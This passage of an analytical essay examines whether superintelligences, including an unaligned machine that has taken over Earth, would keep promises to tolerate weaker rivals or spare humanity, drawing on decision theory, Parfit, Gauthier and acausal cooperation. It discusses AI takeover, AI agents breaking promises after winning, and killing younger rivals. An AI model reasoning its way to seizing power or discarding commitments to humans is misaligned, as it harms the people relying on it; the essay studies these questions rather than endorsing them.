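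A jointly built successor may be easier to check than a rival, since the parties can choose a design that both understand. But the parties still have to be roughly equal. If one is much better at hiding things, the other can't be sure what they have built. An agent that is already far behind also can't insist on a joint project.

The parties could also appoint delegates with goals of their own. If a company puts a manager in charge whose job is to keep it in the market regardless of profits, competitors will expect it to resist them more stubbornly. But a delegate as complex as the agent that sent it is no easier to understand. The essay suggests training a delegate in the open for one deal. Such a delegate might negotiate well, but enforcing the deal would probably take a more general agent, which the other side would again have to trust.

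### Whom a self-binding agent leaves out

Under *causal decision theory*, an agent should choose the act whose effects are best, given what it now knows. A causal agent that has reached the city won't pay the driver, because paying has no good effects. But it will bind itself to pay if it can do so before the driver looks at it, because the binding causes the driver to offer the ride. So causal agents have good reason to use the methods above, but only toward some rivals.

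Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* uses a thought experiment to show the limit. Tomorrow you will play a game with 19 exact copies of yourself, which a perfectly reliable being called Omega will make tonight. Each player can either cooperate, which adds $2,000 to every other player's winnings, or defect, which adds $5,000 to its own. Each player gets $38,000 if all 20 cooperate and $5,000 if all defect. Omega leaves you a book on how to commit yourself to any action by self-hypnosis.

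If you are a causal agent who cares only about your own winnings, you and your copies will all defect tomorrow, because by then none of you can affect the others. But tonight there is still only one of you, and any change you make to yourself will carry over to all your copies, so it is in your interest to read the book.

A causal agent could go further and adopt a general rule that it will do whatever it would have wanted to commit itself to when it adopted the rule. But Oesterheld points out that this rule doesn't cover copies or predictions made from an earlier version of the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise observe that, under causal theory, an agent should stop using the theory for future problems of this kind but keep using it for those already under way.

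Oddly, whether a causal agent has reason to include a rival in its toleration promise depends on when the rival studied it. Suppose the agent rewrites itself on Tuesday. If a rival reads the new code on Wednesday and decides to tolerate the agent, the rewrite helped cause that decision, so the agent has reason to include this rival. Another rival studied the agent on Monday and will act on what it learned then. Even if this rival foresaw the rewrite, the rewrite couldn't have caused its prediction, so the agent gains nothing by protecting it. If the Monday rival foresees this lack of protection too, it won't tolerate the agent.

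Rivals in contact with each other can solve this easily, because a rival that read the agent's code on Monday can read it again on Wednesday. This doesn't work for rivals too far apart to check again. Even among neighbors, a causal agent should bind itself as early as it can, before anyone has made a final decision based on its old code.

### What other theories advise the hitchhiker

A promise would be more secure if keeping it were rational even when nothing prevented breaking it. Whether it is rational depends on which theory of rational choice one accepts.

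Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent chooses the act it would be happiest to learn it had done. This sometimes leads to cooperation where causal theory doesn't. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against a psychological twin, cooperating is good news because it suggests the twin is cooperating too. But a traveller who has reached the city already knows the driver trusted her. Paying would give her no further evidence about the driver and would leave her $1,000 poorer, so under evidential theory, too, she should not pay.

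*Functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose as a replacement for both, treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function. The agent asks which output would lead to the best results, counting every place where it makes a difference. Their analogy is two calculators on opposite sides of the world working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but it makes no sense to imagine one correctly showing a different answer while the other stays the same. A driver who predicts accurately has, in effect, run the traveller's decision procedure in her own head. The traveller therefore pays, because if that procedure led to "don't pay", it very probably did so in the driver's head too, and the traveller would still be in the desert.

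Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one had. The agent then gets the benefit of binding itself without having to foresee every situation or use resources to bind itself. They rely mainly on the fact that agents who reason this way end up better off.

Defenders of causal theory accept that these agents do better, but argue that the situation rewards irrationality. Some also accept that a rational agent may later refuse to do what it would earlier have bound itself to do. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a predictor could unfairly reward a silly method, such as always choosing the option that comes first alphabetically. But the driver cares only whether the traveller will pay, not how she decides.

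Philosophers haven't settled the dispute. In the related Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if she expected the agent to leave the second. Oesterheld, who himself rejects causal theory, cites a survey published in 2014 in which about 30% of philosophers would take both boxes, as causal theory advises, and about 20% would take only the closed one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both. A weaker agent therefore can't rely on the winner rejecting causal theory.

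Functional theory is also incomplete. What it recommends depends on whether the other party's conduct depended on the agent's decision procedure or was merely correlated with it, and Yudkowsky and Soares call working out such dependencies perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. A rival that acted on a proof about the agent's code, as FairBot does, clearly depended on that procedure. But suppose the rival trusted the agent because the agent's makers came from a peaceful civilization. After winning, the agent could reason that its decision had made no difference to that trust, and functional theory would give it no reason to keep its word.

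### The winner that never needed the promise

The hitchhiker survives because the driver trusted her, but a winner may have gained nothing from the toleration promise, which was meant to protect it if it lost. If the promise prevented a destructive fight, the winner did benefit, much like the hitchhiker. But if the winner would have won easily without the promise, its position is closer to a case called *counterfactual mugging*.

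In Oesterheld's version, Omega tosses a coin. If it lands tails, Omega will ask you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega will give you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails, so Omega asks for the money, and you will get nothing in return. But before seeing the coin, anyone who could commit to paying should do so, because the commitment is worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950 on average.

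The contest between the rivals takes the place of the coin toss. For the square-root agent in the earlier example, a promise to leave the loser a tenth is worth about 0.13 before the contest at even odds, even though the winner later gives up 0.05 and gets nothing in return. The loser doesn't have to be a perfect predictor like Omega. If each agent would spare the other only after predicting that the other would do the same, the square-root agent does better by being the kind that keeps its word, as long as such predictions are right more than about 58% of the time.

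*Updateless decision theory* was designed for such cases. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have been best to choose before it learned its situation. Its actions can still depend on what it learns, as with the policy "pay on tails", but it doesn't abandon a policy just because it learns that it has to pay. Functional decision theory, as Yudkowsky and Soares set it out, leads to the same answer, and they prefer a formulation in which the agent compares whole policies.

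| Decision theory | What the agent asks | Pays the driver? | Pays Omega on tails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Which act will have the best effects, given what I now know? | No | No |
| Evidential | Which act would be the best news, given what I now know? | No | No |
| Functional | Which output of my decision procedure would lead to the best results? | Yes | Yes |
| Updateless | Which policy would have been best before I learned my situation? | Yes | Yes |

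These answers assume that the agent hasn't already bound itself. A causal agent would bind itself in counterfactual mugging too, but only if Omega will base its prediction on the agent as it is after binding itself. Oesterheld says that he and many others who reject causal theory would argue for committing yourself at any time before you learn how the coin fell, even if Omega had already studied you.

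The damage comes from learning the result, so an evidential agent that foresees it would give something up to avoid the information. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against evidential theory, since in economics a fully rational agent should never expect to be harmed by learning something. Still, it suggests that evidential agents could divide their territory before finding out which of them is stronger.

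Under updateless reasoning, a winner keeps only those toleration promises that were worth making in the first place. A linear agent at even odds was indifferent to dividing a fixed stock, so it has no particular reason to keep its promise afterwards. The square-root agent had reason to promise the loser a tenth of the stock only if its own chance of winning was below 86%.

The winner also has to decide how early a point to judge its policies from. The odds may have been even before either agent was built, but by the time the winner could first reason, it may have known that it was years ahead. If it judges its policies from that later point, the promise may never have looked worthwhile. A rival that wants to rely on an updateless agent therefore has to know which starting point the agent uses, as well as which theory.

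### Gauthier's argument

Gauthier tried to show that even an agent concerned only with its own utility would be rational to keep such promises. If we were purely self-interested, he argued, we would intend to break agreements whenever breaking them benefited us. Other people can partly detect this intention, so they would exclude us from agreements that benefit everyone. We would therefore do better to be trustworthy. Gauthier then added that if a disposition is rational to have, the acts it leads to are also rational.

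Whether trustworthiness pays depends on how well agents recognize one another. Suppose a share *r* of a population are conditional cooperators, who tolerate anyone they take to be their own kind and suppress everyone else. The rest always suppress. Agents meet in random pairs and play the toleration game, with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. Let *p* be the probability that two conditional cooperators recognize each other, and *q* the probability that a conditional cooperator mistakes a suppressor for its own kind and is exploited.

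When a conditional cooperator meets another, it gets 2 if they recognize each other and 1 if they don't, for an average of 1 + *p*. When it meets a suppressor, it gets 0 if it is fooled and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 − *q*. Its overall average is

*r*(1 + *p*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*) = 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*.

A suppressor gets 3 when it fools a conditional cooperator and 1 in every other case, so its average is 1 + 2*rq*. The conditional cooperator does better when *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* > 2*rq*, which simplifies to

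*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

If half the population are conditional cooperators, they have to be more than 3 times as likely to recognize each other as to be fooled. If only a tenth are, the ratio must exceed 11, because they meet pretenders much more often than they meet each other. If they recognize each other 90% of the time (*p* = 0.9), they must be fooled less than 30% of the time when they are half the population, and less than about 8% of the time when they are a tenth. Even if nearly everyone cooperates conditionally, the ratio must exceed 2, since a lone suppressor gains from each mistake.

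With these payoffs, being exploited is only one point worse than mutual suppression, but it may be much worse in a contest that can end in destruction. If the payoff for being exploited falls from 0 to −10, the required ratio rises from 3 to 13 when half the agents are conditional cooperators, and from 11 to 101 when a tenth are. Agents may still benefit from being trustworthy, but only if they are close to transparent.

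### Parfit's bombs and coconuts

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) accepts that it can be rational to become trustworthy, but denies that this makes it rational to keep a promise when breaking it would be better for you.

His main example takes place on a desert island. You have become the kind of person who carries out threats, and you keep trying to enslave me by threatening to set off a bomb. We can each see what the other is really like, so I protect myself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a careless moment, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. It was rational for me to become a threat-ignorer, so on Gauthier's original view it is rational for me to keep the coconut and die. Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion.

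Gauthier later revised his view to say that an agent should act on a disposition only if it still has reason to think that acquiring the disposition made its life go better as a whole. Parfit replies by supposing that the same disposition saved the agent's life some time ago. The revised view then still implies that the agent should die over a coconut, even if rescuers have just landed on the beach.

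Parfit suggests that Gauthier could retreat further and say that an act is rational only if having the disposition is good for the agent when the agent acts. This deals with the coconut example, but Gauthier could then no longer prove what he wanted to prove. Being trustworthy benefits us while we are negotiating, but when the time comes to keep a promise that we could break quickly and in secret, it would be better for us to lose our trustworthiness just long enough to break it.

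Gauthier's original view binds every winner that had good reason to make the toleration promise. Under his revised view, a winner that gave up a tenth of everything by acquiring the disposition is bound only if the promise saved it from a greater loss, such as a fight that would have destroyed more than a tenth. A winner that would have won easily without the promise gained nothing from the disposition, so it is not bound. Under the last version, no winner is bound, because the loser has nothing left to offer. So even a winner that follows Gauthier might break its promise, depending on which version it accepts.

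Gauthier also argued that we would do better believing his theory than believing the standard one, on which an act is rational if it is best for us. Parfit replies that a false belief can be useful. He also reports the philosopher Shelly Kagan's objection that if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's must be false, because the two contradict each other. If the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter that it recommends believing Gauthier's.

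The same reply may seem to apply to functional decision theory, since its defenders also appeal to how well its followers do. Their partial answer is that a demon could reward people for believing any theory, whereas the driver responds only to what the traveller would do, which her reasoning determines. A causal theorist can still insist that the traveller is now in the city and that her reasoning can no longer gain her anything. The two sides then disagree about whether a rational agent should judge its options from its current situation or as part of a policy, and neither has an argument that the other must accept.

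### The toxin puzzle

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka devised a thought experiment that separates an intention from the act it concerns. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable scanner will check your intention, and if you pass, the money will be in your account by morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money. Kavka rules out tricks such as hypnosis or hiring someone to punish you if you don't drink.

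You know at midnight that by the afternoon you will already have the money or not, and that drinking will only make you ill. Kavka concluded that you probably can't form the intention, however much you want the million, because intending to do something requires a reason to do it, and the prize is a reason to intend to drink but not to drink.

If Kavka is right, an eventual winner that follows causal decision theory can't sincerely intend, when it makes the promise, to tolerate its rival after winning, because it can foresee that it will then have no reason to. On Gauthier's original view, you can intend to drink Kavka's toxin, because drinking it is part of a course of action that leaves you much better off than refusing the offer. Parfit would answer that you have reason to make yourself intend to drink it, if you can, but no reason to drink it.

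Functional theory's advice depends on how the scanner works. If it predicts whether you will drink, you should drink, for the same reason that you should pay the driver. If it only detects your state of mind at midnight, the best agent would be one that can sincerely intend to drink and then change its mind in the morning. A rival should therefore be wary of any test of sincerity, because an agent may promise sincerely and still think differently after it wins. The rival has to predict how the agent will reason then.

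### Wanting to keep the promise

The toxin puzzle has no driver to betray, and this may change how people feel about it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the hitchhiker with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The two problems have the same structure, but people who would pay the driver often think it rational to take the extra $1,000 from the boxes. One possible reason is that a traveller who doesn't pay betrays someone who saved her life. If so, many people who pay do it because they don't want to cheat the driver, rather than because they accept an unusual theory of rational choice.

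Agents with such values don't need a special theory. A causal agent that would give up more than $1,000 to avoid breaking its word pays the driver because it prefers that outcome. MacIntosh thinks Gauthier's argument works best when read this way. On this reading, an agent gives itself a new preference for cooperating with those who share that preference, strong enough to outweigh what it could gain by cheating. It has a selfish reason to do this, since others will then cooperate with it. Once it has the preference, it most wants to cooperate, so it has no reason to look for a way out of its promise.

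MacIntosh insists that the new preference must change the agent's overall balance of preferences. Resolving to cooperate, or acting as if one wanted to, isn't enough, because an agent that still prefers on balance to defect will ask why it should stick to its resolution. A superintelligence that edits its own goals could follow this advice by modifying itself. The same question of timing would arise, since a causal agent would give itself the new preference only toward rivals whose decisions the change could still affect. An agent that got the value from its makers or upbringing, without any such calculation, might keep its word to everyone, including those who trusted it for bad reasons.

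Valuing a promise is still different from being committed to it, because a value can be outweighed, while a commitment is supposed to hold whatever the agent later stands to gain. Suppose that the square-root agent values keeping its word at 0.1, where owning everything is worth 1. It would lose 0.05 by leaving the loser a tenth of the resources, so it would keep that promise, but it would lose 0.29 by leaving half, so it would break that one. It will keep its word only if it has promised less than about 19%. A value can also change as the agent learns and reflects, unless the agent takes steps to preserve it, which would again be a kind of lock.

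Other agents also have to be able to see that an agent values keeping its promises. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* observes that caring about one's commitments doesn't by itself make them credible, though an agent's history may provide evidence that it cares. But a record of honest dealing is weak evidence of how an agent would act in a decisive contest, because when the stakes rise over time, most agents would rather be honest while they are low, whatever they plan to do later. A commenter on the essay replies that if small acts of honesty persuade nobody, dishonest agents will stop bothering with them, and these acts will become better evidence again. That may keep a good record from becoming worthless, but the record would still be weak evidence of how an agent would behave with a whole universe at stake.

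How much a promise requires them to give up therefore matters a great deal for agents that keep their word because they want to. If the square-root winner has promised its rival one star out of 100 billion, it gives up about five trillionths of the value of owning everything by keeping the promise, so even a very faint preference for honesty would be enough.

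## Promises between agents that have never met

A winner that values honesty will keep its promises, but it may meet agents to which it never promised anything. Superintelligences in different galaxies could grow for millions of years before exchanging a message, and by then one might be so far ahead that it saw no reason to bargain.

Some theorists think that such agents could still cooperate. In *acausal cooperation*, agents that cannot communicate rely on predicting or resembling one another. A toleration promise of this kind would take four steps:

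1. An agent works out what kinds of agent it might meet, from what it knows about how civilizations arise and what machines they build.
2. It infers what each kind would promise, given that each is thinking about the same problem.
3. It binds itself to the promise that serves it best against that mixture of agents.
4. If it ever meets one of them, each inspects the other and acts on what it finds.

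Agents that expect to meet don't need an unusual theory of choice to bind themselves. Even an agent that considers only the causal effects of its choices has reason to bind itself early if it thinks that later rivals will read its code and respond. But because these agents can't communicate before they meet, they can't agree on a wording, and their promises may fail each other's tests. Agents that will never meet have no fourth step, so their promises depend entirely on the second step.

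### Predicting a rival and resembling it

Prediction is one ground for the second step. If each agent can predict what the other will do, and tolerates only those it expects to tolerate it, each has reason to be tolerant. But accurate prediction isn't enough. An agent that expects to be tolerated whatever it does gets 3 by suppressing and 2 by tolerating, so an agent has reason to tolerate only if its rival's decision depends on its own.

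The other ground for cooperation is the agents' resemblance to one another. In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) calls cooperation on this ground *superrationality* and compares it to division. A schoolgirl who works out 507 ÷ 13 knows that a schoolboy across the country will also get 39 if he calculates correctly, though neither influences the other. If a Prisoner's Dilemma likewise has a single rational answer, all rational players will reach it, so they will all cooperate or all defect. Each does better if all cooperate than if all defect, so Hofstadter concludes that the rational answer is to cooperate. Each player must also trust the others to see this, and to trust everyone else to see it.

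In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter ran a prisoner's dilemma with twenty friends. Each sent him a single choice, to cooperate or defect, which applied against all nineteen others. When two cooperators were paired, each earned $3, and when two defectors were paired, each earned $1. A defector paired with a cooperator earned $5, and the cooperator got nothing. Everyone would have earned $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each.

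One of the defectors, Scott Buresh, found that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time. He assumed he was typical, predicted six or seven cooperators, and defected because a defector would then earn about three times as much as a cooperator. His prediction was accurate, but he used his similarity to the others only to estimate how many would cooperate, then treated that number as fixed when he made his own choice. Hofstadter objects that the other players were making the same calculation, so Buresh should have expected them to reach the same conclusion.

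How close does the resemblance have to be? Let *p* be the probability that a rival tolerates an agent if the agent tolerates it, and *q* the probability that the rival tolerates the agent if the agent suppresses it. In the toleration game, tolerating is worth 2*p* on average and suppressing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*. Tolerating is better when

*p* − *q* > 1/2.

The agent's own choice therefore has to shift its estimate of the rival's choice by more than 50 percentage points. Exact copies meet this condition easily, but two superintelligences from different biological species, built by different methods for different purposes, may not. An agent that follows causal decision theory ignores this shift when it chooses.

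The two grounds can also conflict. Oesterheld notes that we usually have other evidence about how people think and behave, so we learn little more about them from our own decisions. A superintelligence that has studied its rival closely may already be sure what the rival will do. If so, *p* and *q* are nearly equal, and an evidential agent has no reason to tolerate the rival's values. A functional agent may still have a reason if the rival reached its decision by predicting or reproducing the agent's reasoning.

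### Cooperation across a very large universe

Resemblance may matter most between agents that can never observe each other, because they know the least about each other. Oesterheld applies superrationality to agents in parts of the universe too far apart to affect each other. He uses "multiverse" loosely for any universe big enough to hold very many agents, including a single infinite one. Some of those agents probably reason about cooperation much as we do but want different things. If we give their values some weight, that is evidence that they give some weight to ours.

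In his example, an agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. It can reduce suffering slightly further, which is worth 1 to its own cause, or create a happy society that makes art and does science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere with broader values. Far away, another agent cares mainly about art and lives in a fascinating world full of misery that it could easily relieve. If each helps the other's cause, each gives up a little and gains a lot. If the first agent has one such counterpart, loses 1 by helping and gains 100 if the other helps, it should help if doing so raises the chance that the other helps by more than one percentage point.

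Having many players can also make up for weak resemblance between them. Suppose the 20 players in Oesterheld's game with Omega are similar but not exact copies. A player should then cooperate if doing so raises every other player's chance of cooperating by more than about 13 percentage points. With 1,001 players, the threshold falls to a quarter of a percentage point.

Oesterheld also argues that this kind of cooperation needs no reciprocity. We should help superrational agents that can't help us, because our decision may be correlated with the decisions of other agents that can help us but that we can't help. A winner is in this position because the loser it faces has nothing to offer, but in some contests elsewhere, an agent with the winner's values has lost. By tolerating its own loser, the winner gets evidence that winners like itself tolerate losers in those contests. So even an evidential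 agent that already knows it has won may have a reason to keep its promise.

The reason to keep such a promise is only as strong as the gain from the exchange. Agents that value resources linearly gain nothing by swapping one star for another. The winner must leave the loser something that is worth more to the loser than to the winner, such as a home planet that the loser wants to keep and the winner would barely miss.

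The deal also depends on several assumptions. Agents must care what happens in places they will never see, so a machine that wants only to protect its own memory banks has no reason to join. They must also be able to guess one another's goals and help advance them. Oesterheld thinks that biological and cultural evolution provide at least weak evidence about what those goals are. This evidence is probably better for evolved creatures than for the machines they build, since evolution gives no reason to predict the variable A.

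He wants to count the values only of agents who cooperate on the same basis. Ideally, they would all maximize the same weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that give each an equal gain from the compromise. Strangers would find these weights hard to calculate separately. If two agents estimate the population differently, they will choose different weights, and each may think the other is giving it too little weight.

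### A norm that strangers might find separately

Critch suggests that strangers should look for general norms, which he calls *acausal normalcy*, instead of trying to guess the terms of particular trades. Much like a moral philosopher, an agent would ask what a wide range of reflective agents could agree on. Critch thinks agents would do better to use arguments than nested simulations, because an argument about someone else's argument can be short.

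He supports this with a result called Payor's lemma. As before, □*x* means that Peano arithmetic (PA) has a proof of *x*. Let *x* be the statement "every agent in the group respects the norm". Suppose each agent respects the norm if it can prove that □*x* → *x*, meaning that the group would respect the norm if PA could prove that it did. PA can then verify from the agents' designs that □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. The rest takes four steps:

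1. If *x* is true, then "□*x* → *x*" is true as well. PA can prove this.
2. So PA can turn any proof of *x* into a proof of "□*x* → *x*". In symbols, PA proves □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*).
3. Together with what PA knows about the agents, this gives □*x* → *x*.
4. PA can check that proof, so it proves □(□*x* → *x*). From this and the agents' designs, it proves *x*.

Every agent therefore finds the proof it needs and respects the norm. Agents can support a norm because others support it without circular reasoning, and the argument works for any number of agents. But it works equally well for any norm, so the choice of norm needs a separate argument. For example, if *x* were "every agent suppresses strangers", agents designed around that rule would all suppress strangers.

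Critch's candidate is respect for boundaries, which he thinks is probably common. Cells have membranes, animals have skin, families have fences and states have borders. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. On a cosmic scale, a civilization would ask before visiting another or filling its surroundings with copies of itself. Critch expects wide agreement on this because the beings who would have to agree depend on boundaries to exist.

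A norm of respecting boundaries suits the version of the toleration promise in which the weaker agent keeps its own star system. Strangers can also follow it without guessing one another's values, since an agent can leave a place alone without knowing what its inhabitants want. But the argument for the norm is weak. An agent that needs a boundary has a reason to defend its own, but it will respect others' only if it expects something in return. Every predator, for example, has a skin and lives by getting through the skins of other animals. The norm also doesn't settle who may take an empty galaxy that two agents reach at the same time.

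Critch doesn't claim that such norms are self-enforcing. People often treat one another badly, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey these norms.

### Modelling a stronger mind

In *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, 9-tsiak is a few milliseconds old when it simulates the most powerful mind in the universe. A real young superintelligence could not fully simulate such a mind, because the older one would have far more computing power, but it may not need to. A weak chess player can predict that a grandmaster will win without being able to predict the moves. Similarly, a weaker agent might reason that any superintelligence unsure of its rank would want insurance, even if it knew nothing else about how a stronger one thinks.

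A prediction about strong agents in general may give the stronger agent, A, no reason to fulfil it. Suppose B believes that 90% of strong agents keep their word, and so tolerates every strong agent. Even if B is right, A will get B's toleration whether or not it keeps its word, so it gains nothing by doing so. B needs a prediction that would have been different if A were going to break its promise.

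A functional agent might answer that B's estimate came from reasoning about agents like A, so A's decision is in effect part of what B estimated. The strength of this answer depends on how broadly A defines the class of agents like itself. A strong agent may think that only near copies make decisions that reflect its own. There is no agreed method for measuring this, and an agent that would gain from a narrow definition is likely to look hard for reasons to adopt one.

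### How many agents would promise

9-tsiak accepts the terms because it expects "all reasonable superintelligences" to do the same, which is a large assumption. Hofstadter's friends were clever, and he told them in his letter that the others were too, yet only six cooperated. At least three of those had reasons unrelated to superrationality. One tossed a coin, one disliked the thought of exploiting people, and one didn't want a magazine to record him as a defector. Robert Axelrod, whose tournaments had shown how well cooperation does in repeated games, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round.

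Superintelligences would surely understand the argument better than twenty people playing for small sums, so the players' choices are weak evidence about them. But they might understand the argument and still not accept it, and greater intelligence may even make them more nervous. Hofstadter discusses a game that his friend Bob Wolf invented, in which twenty people each decide whether to push a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. A player who suspects that someone might waver starts to waver too, then realizes that the others must be thinking the same. Hofstadter calls this *reverberant doubt* and thinks quick reasoners would succumb to it sooner than slow ones.

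If each of the other nineteen players has the same independent chance of pushing, a player does better to hold back as long as that chance is below about 11%. With a thousand others, the limit is about 0.2%. A promise that collapsed as soon as any superintelligence refused it would therefore be hopeless in a large universe. The toleration promise is sturdier because it works between pairs of agents. An agent that refuses it threatens those it meets, but the others can go on tolerating one another.

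Some agents may have goals that give them no reason to join. Murphy, a commenter on the story, imagines a machine whose botched goal is best achieved by destroying itself and much of the neighboring galaxy. Another commenter, Jules, doubts the story's premise that age decides everything. Jules argues that once a superintelligence has made the easy improvements to itself, its power should grow about as fast as it can take over new star systems, so a lucky location could matter more than an early start. If Jules is right, agents will stay unsure of their rank for longer, and more of them will want insurance.

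If only one superintelligence in a million promises to tolerate rival values, an infinite universe still contains infinitely many that do, and an agent that cares about its values everywhere can benefit from their promises. But an agent that cares only about surviving where it is needs the next superintelligence it meets to have made the promise, and the chance of that is one in a million.

### What a simulated partner's consent is worth

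9-tsiak reaches its agreement with a model of Older Brother that it built. The model is frightened of older rivals because 9-tsiak reasoned that the real Older Brother would have been. If this reasoning is wrong, the model's consent is not evidence that the real Older Brother would have agreed. Running the simulation can show what follows from 9-tsiak's assumptions, including consequences it had missed, but can't confirm that the assumptions are true.

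Suppose 9-tsiak thinks there is a 40% chance that its model matches the real rival in every way that matters. If the model agrees, 9-tsiak can be at least 40% confident that the rival would too, and any further confidence has to come from other models of the rival. It should simulate many plausible rivals, including hostile ones, and count how often they agree. If it instead adjusts a single model until that model agrees, it learns nothing about whether the real rival would.

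Even with a perfect model of Older Brother, 9-tsiak would also need to know that the real Older Brother had reason to think about agents like 9-tsiak and to bind itself for their benefit. In the story, Older Brother makes its promise to the young because it fears that it might be young itself. An agent that had good evidence from the start that it was first would not have had this fear and might never have promised anything.

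### Sparing a civilization that has built nothing yet

The promise to spare biological civilizations is harder to defend, because the superintelligences it protects don't exist and can't promise anything in return. Older Brother backs the promise by threatening to destroy any superintelligence that hasn't made it. It would carry out the threat only in a world where its own builders survived, to punish an agent for what that agent would have done in a world where they hadn't.

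A commenter called Loquat supports 9-tsiak's objection that by then Older Brother would have nothing to gain. Any agent considering the matter already exists, and nothing it does can change that. If another superintelligence had destroyed the agent's makers before they built it, the agent would never have existed and could not have taken revenge. Carrying out the threat would also be dangerous, since a rival that had been conquering young civilizations might have more resources and win the war. Loquat thinks an agent would do better to make peace with existing superintelligences and conquer any civilization that might produce another. The established powers would share the universe, like firms that collude to keep newcomers out of a market.

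Older Brother replies that it is an algorithm, and that the algorithm's output can determine whether anything ever runs it. This applies updateless reasoning to a time before the agent existed. Suppose the civilizations on two planets will each build a superintelligence if left alone, and chance decides which comes first. If the first superintelligence takes everything, the second never exists. If both would follow a policy of reserving a tenth of the resources for the latecomer, each possible superintelligence is in the same position as one of two evenly matched rivals, and gains from the policy if it has square-root utility.

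So the reply is consistent only for an agent willing to judge its policies as if it didn't yet know whether it would exist. An updateless agent that judges them from its first moment of thought already knows that it exists, so it has no use for this insurance. A winner might therefore accept the ordinary toleration promise but reject this extension.

The threat could influence such an agent if somebody might really carry it out. Suppose a square-root agent would have to leave alone one star system in a hundred because life might develop there. It would lose about 0.5% of the value of owning everything, so it should comply if doing so lowers its chance of being destroyed by more than about 0.5 percentage points. But an old superintelligence might instead punish agents that let new rivals grow up. Another commenter on the story, suntzuanime, proposes killing all younger superintelligences and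 their precursors on sight. A young agent that takes one hypothetical enforcer seriously has to consider the others too.

A superintelligence that makes this promise also has to decide which possible minds to protect, because almost anything it does will prevent some mind from existing. Mining an asteroid might change the history of a nearby planet and prevent a mind from arising there, but leaving the asteroid alone might prevent a different mind that the mining would have led to. If the promise covered every possible mind equally, it would forbid every action, including doing nothing. The superintelligence therefore has to give more weight to minds that are likely to exist, that would probably make the same promise, and that it can protect with little effort.

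Older Brother's rule does something like this by protecting systems that hold intelligent species or could produce them, though "could" might cover every planet with liquid water. The rule also protects living creatures only as the ancestors of a future machine, so a superintelligence could obey it fully while a plague wiped them out. The superintelligence's own makers might also build a second one with different goals. Taken literally, the promise requires the first to let them try, even though it would have to compete with the second.

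### Whether humans could rely on such reasoning

Humans would be the weaker party if they built a superintelligence with goals of its own. Nate Soares, who helped to develop functional decision theory, argues that the theory would not lead such a machine to leave them a share of the universe. A machine that follows the theory and wants paperclips cooperates only when this gets it more paperclips. Suppose its makers release it because they think there is an even chance that it will keep a promise to leave them half of everything. They would also have released a machine that looked the same to them but would break the promise. Their decision therefore didn't depend on what this machine would do, and it gains nothing by keeping its word.

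The makers could change this only by understanding the machine well enough to tell whether it would keep its promise. Soares thinks that anyone who understood it that well could probably build a machine that shared human values, and so would not need the bargain.

He thinks asking for less doesn't help much. He estimates that one star system is about a 10⁻²⁴ share of the resources within reach. A machine with linear utility would give it up if there were at least that small a chance that its makers' decision had depended on its own. But 10⁻²⁴ is only about the probability of 80 coin tosses all coming up heads. A superintelligence that could study how its makers had inspected it, and see that they had looked in the wrong place, might conclude that the chance was even lower.

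The argument is strong against the hope that a machine will repay humans' trust out of fellow feeling between rational agents. It applies much less to promises between superintelligences that can read each other's code, because their decisions really would depend on each other.

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) disputes Soares's conclusion. It proposes a different trading partner for the machine, humans in worlds where they succeeded in building a superintelligence that shares their values. Those humans would use a small part of their resources to simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI. If a machine in a simulation took over but committed early on to leaving its humans alive and free, the simulators would give it ten real planets. If it harmed them, or first tried to find out whether it was in a simulation, it would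 get at most a server to run on. A young machine that has really taken over Earth can't tell whether it is in a simulation, so it has reason to spare the humans.

Suppose the machine cares only about how many planets it ends up with. If it spares Earth, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is a simulation, so it should spare Earth if it thinks the chance of a simulation is above one in eleven. If humans succeed in 1% of cases, each successful civilization has to run about ten simulations to reach that threshold. It then gives away about 99 planets in rewards, one for every Earth saved in the 99% of worlds where humans failed. Running more simulations with smaller prizes leaves the total unchanged. The machine therefore needs full compensation, and the gain comes entirely from humans who care more about saving people than about having more planets. Matolcsi accepts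 that people who value each additional planet equally would consider the trade a bad deal.

Soares had already raised three objections to trades of this kind. The first is that humanity's failure may be nearly inevitable. If success required 75 independent coin tosses to all go the right way, each successful civilization would owe about 4 × 10²² planets. Matolcsi doubts the odds are that poor, and he sees no reason to calculate them from the present. Worlds whose history diverged from ours 200 years ago could also contribute, as could any civilization similar enough to ours to think of the same plan.

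The second objection is that successful humans could not guess which of countless strange goals had won elsewhere. Matolcsi answers that they don't have to guess, because they can observe the goals of the machine in each simulation they run. The third objection is that these humans might prefer to use their planets for something else. He replies that the plan needs only a small minority willing to give up planets, and he promises to be one of them.

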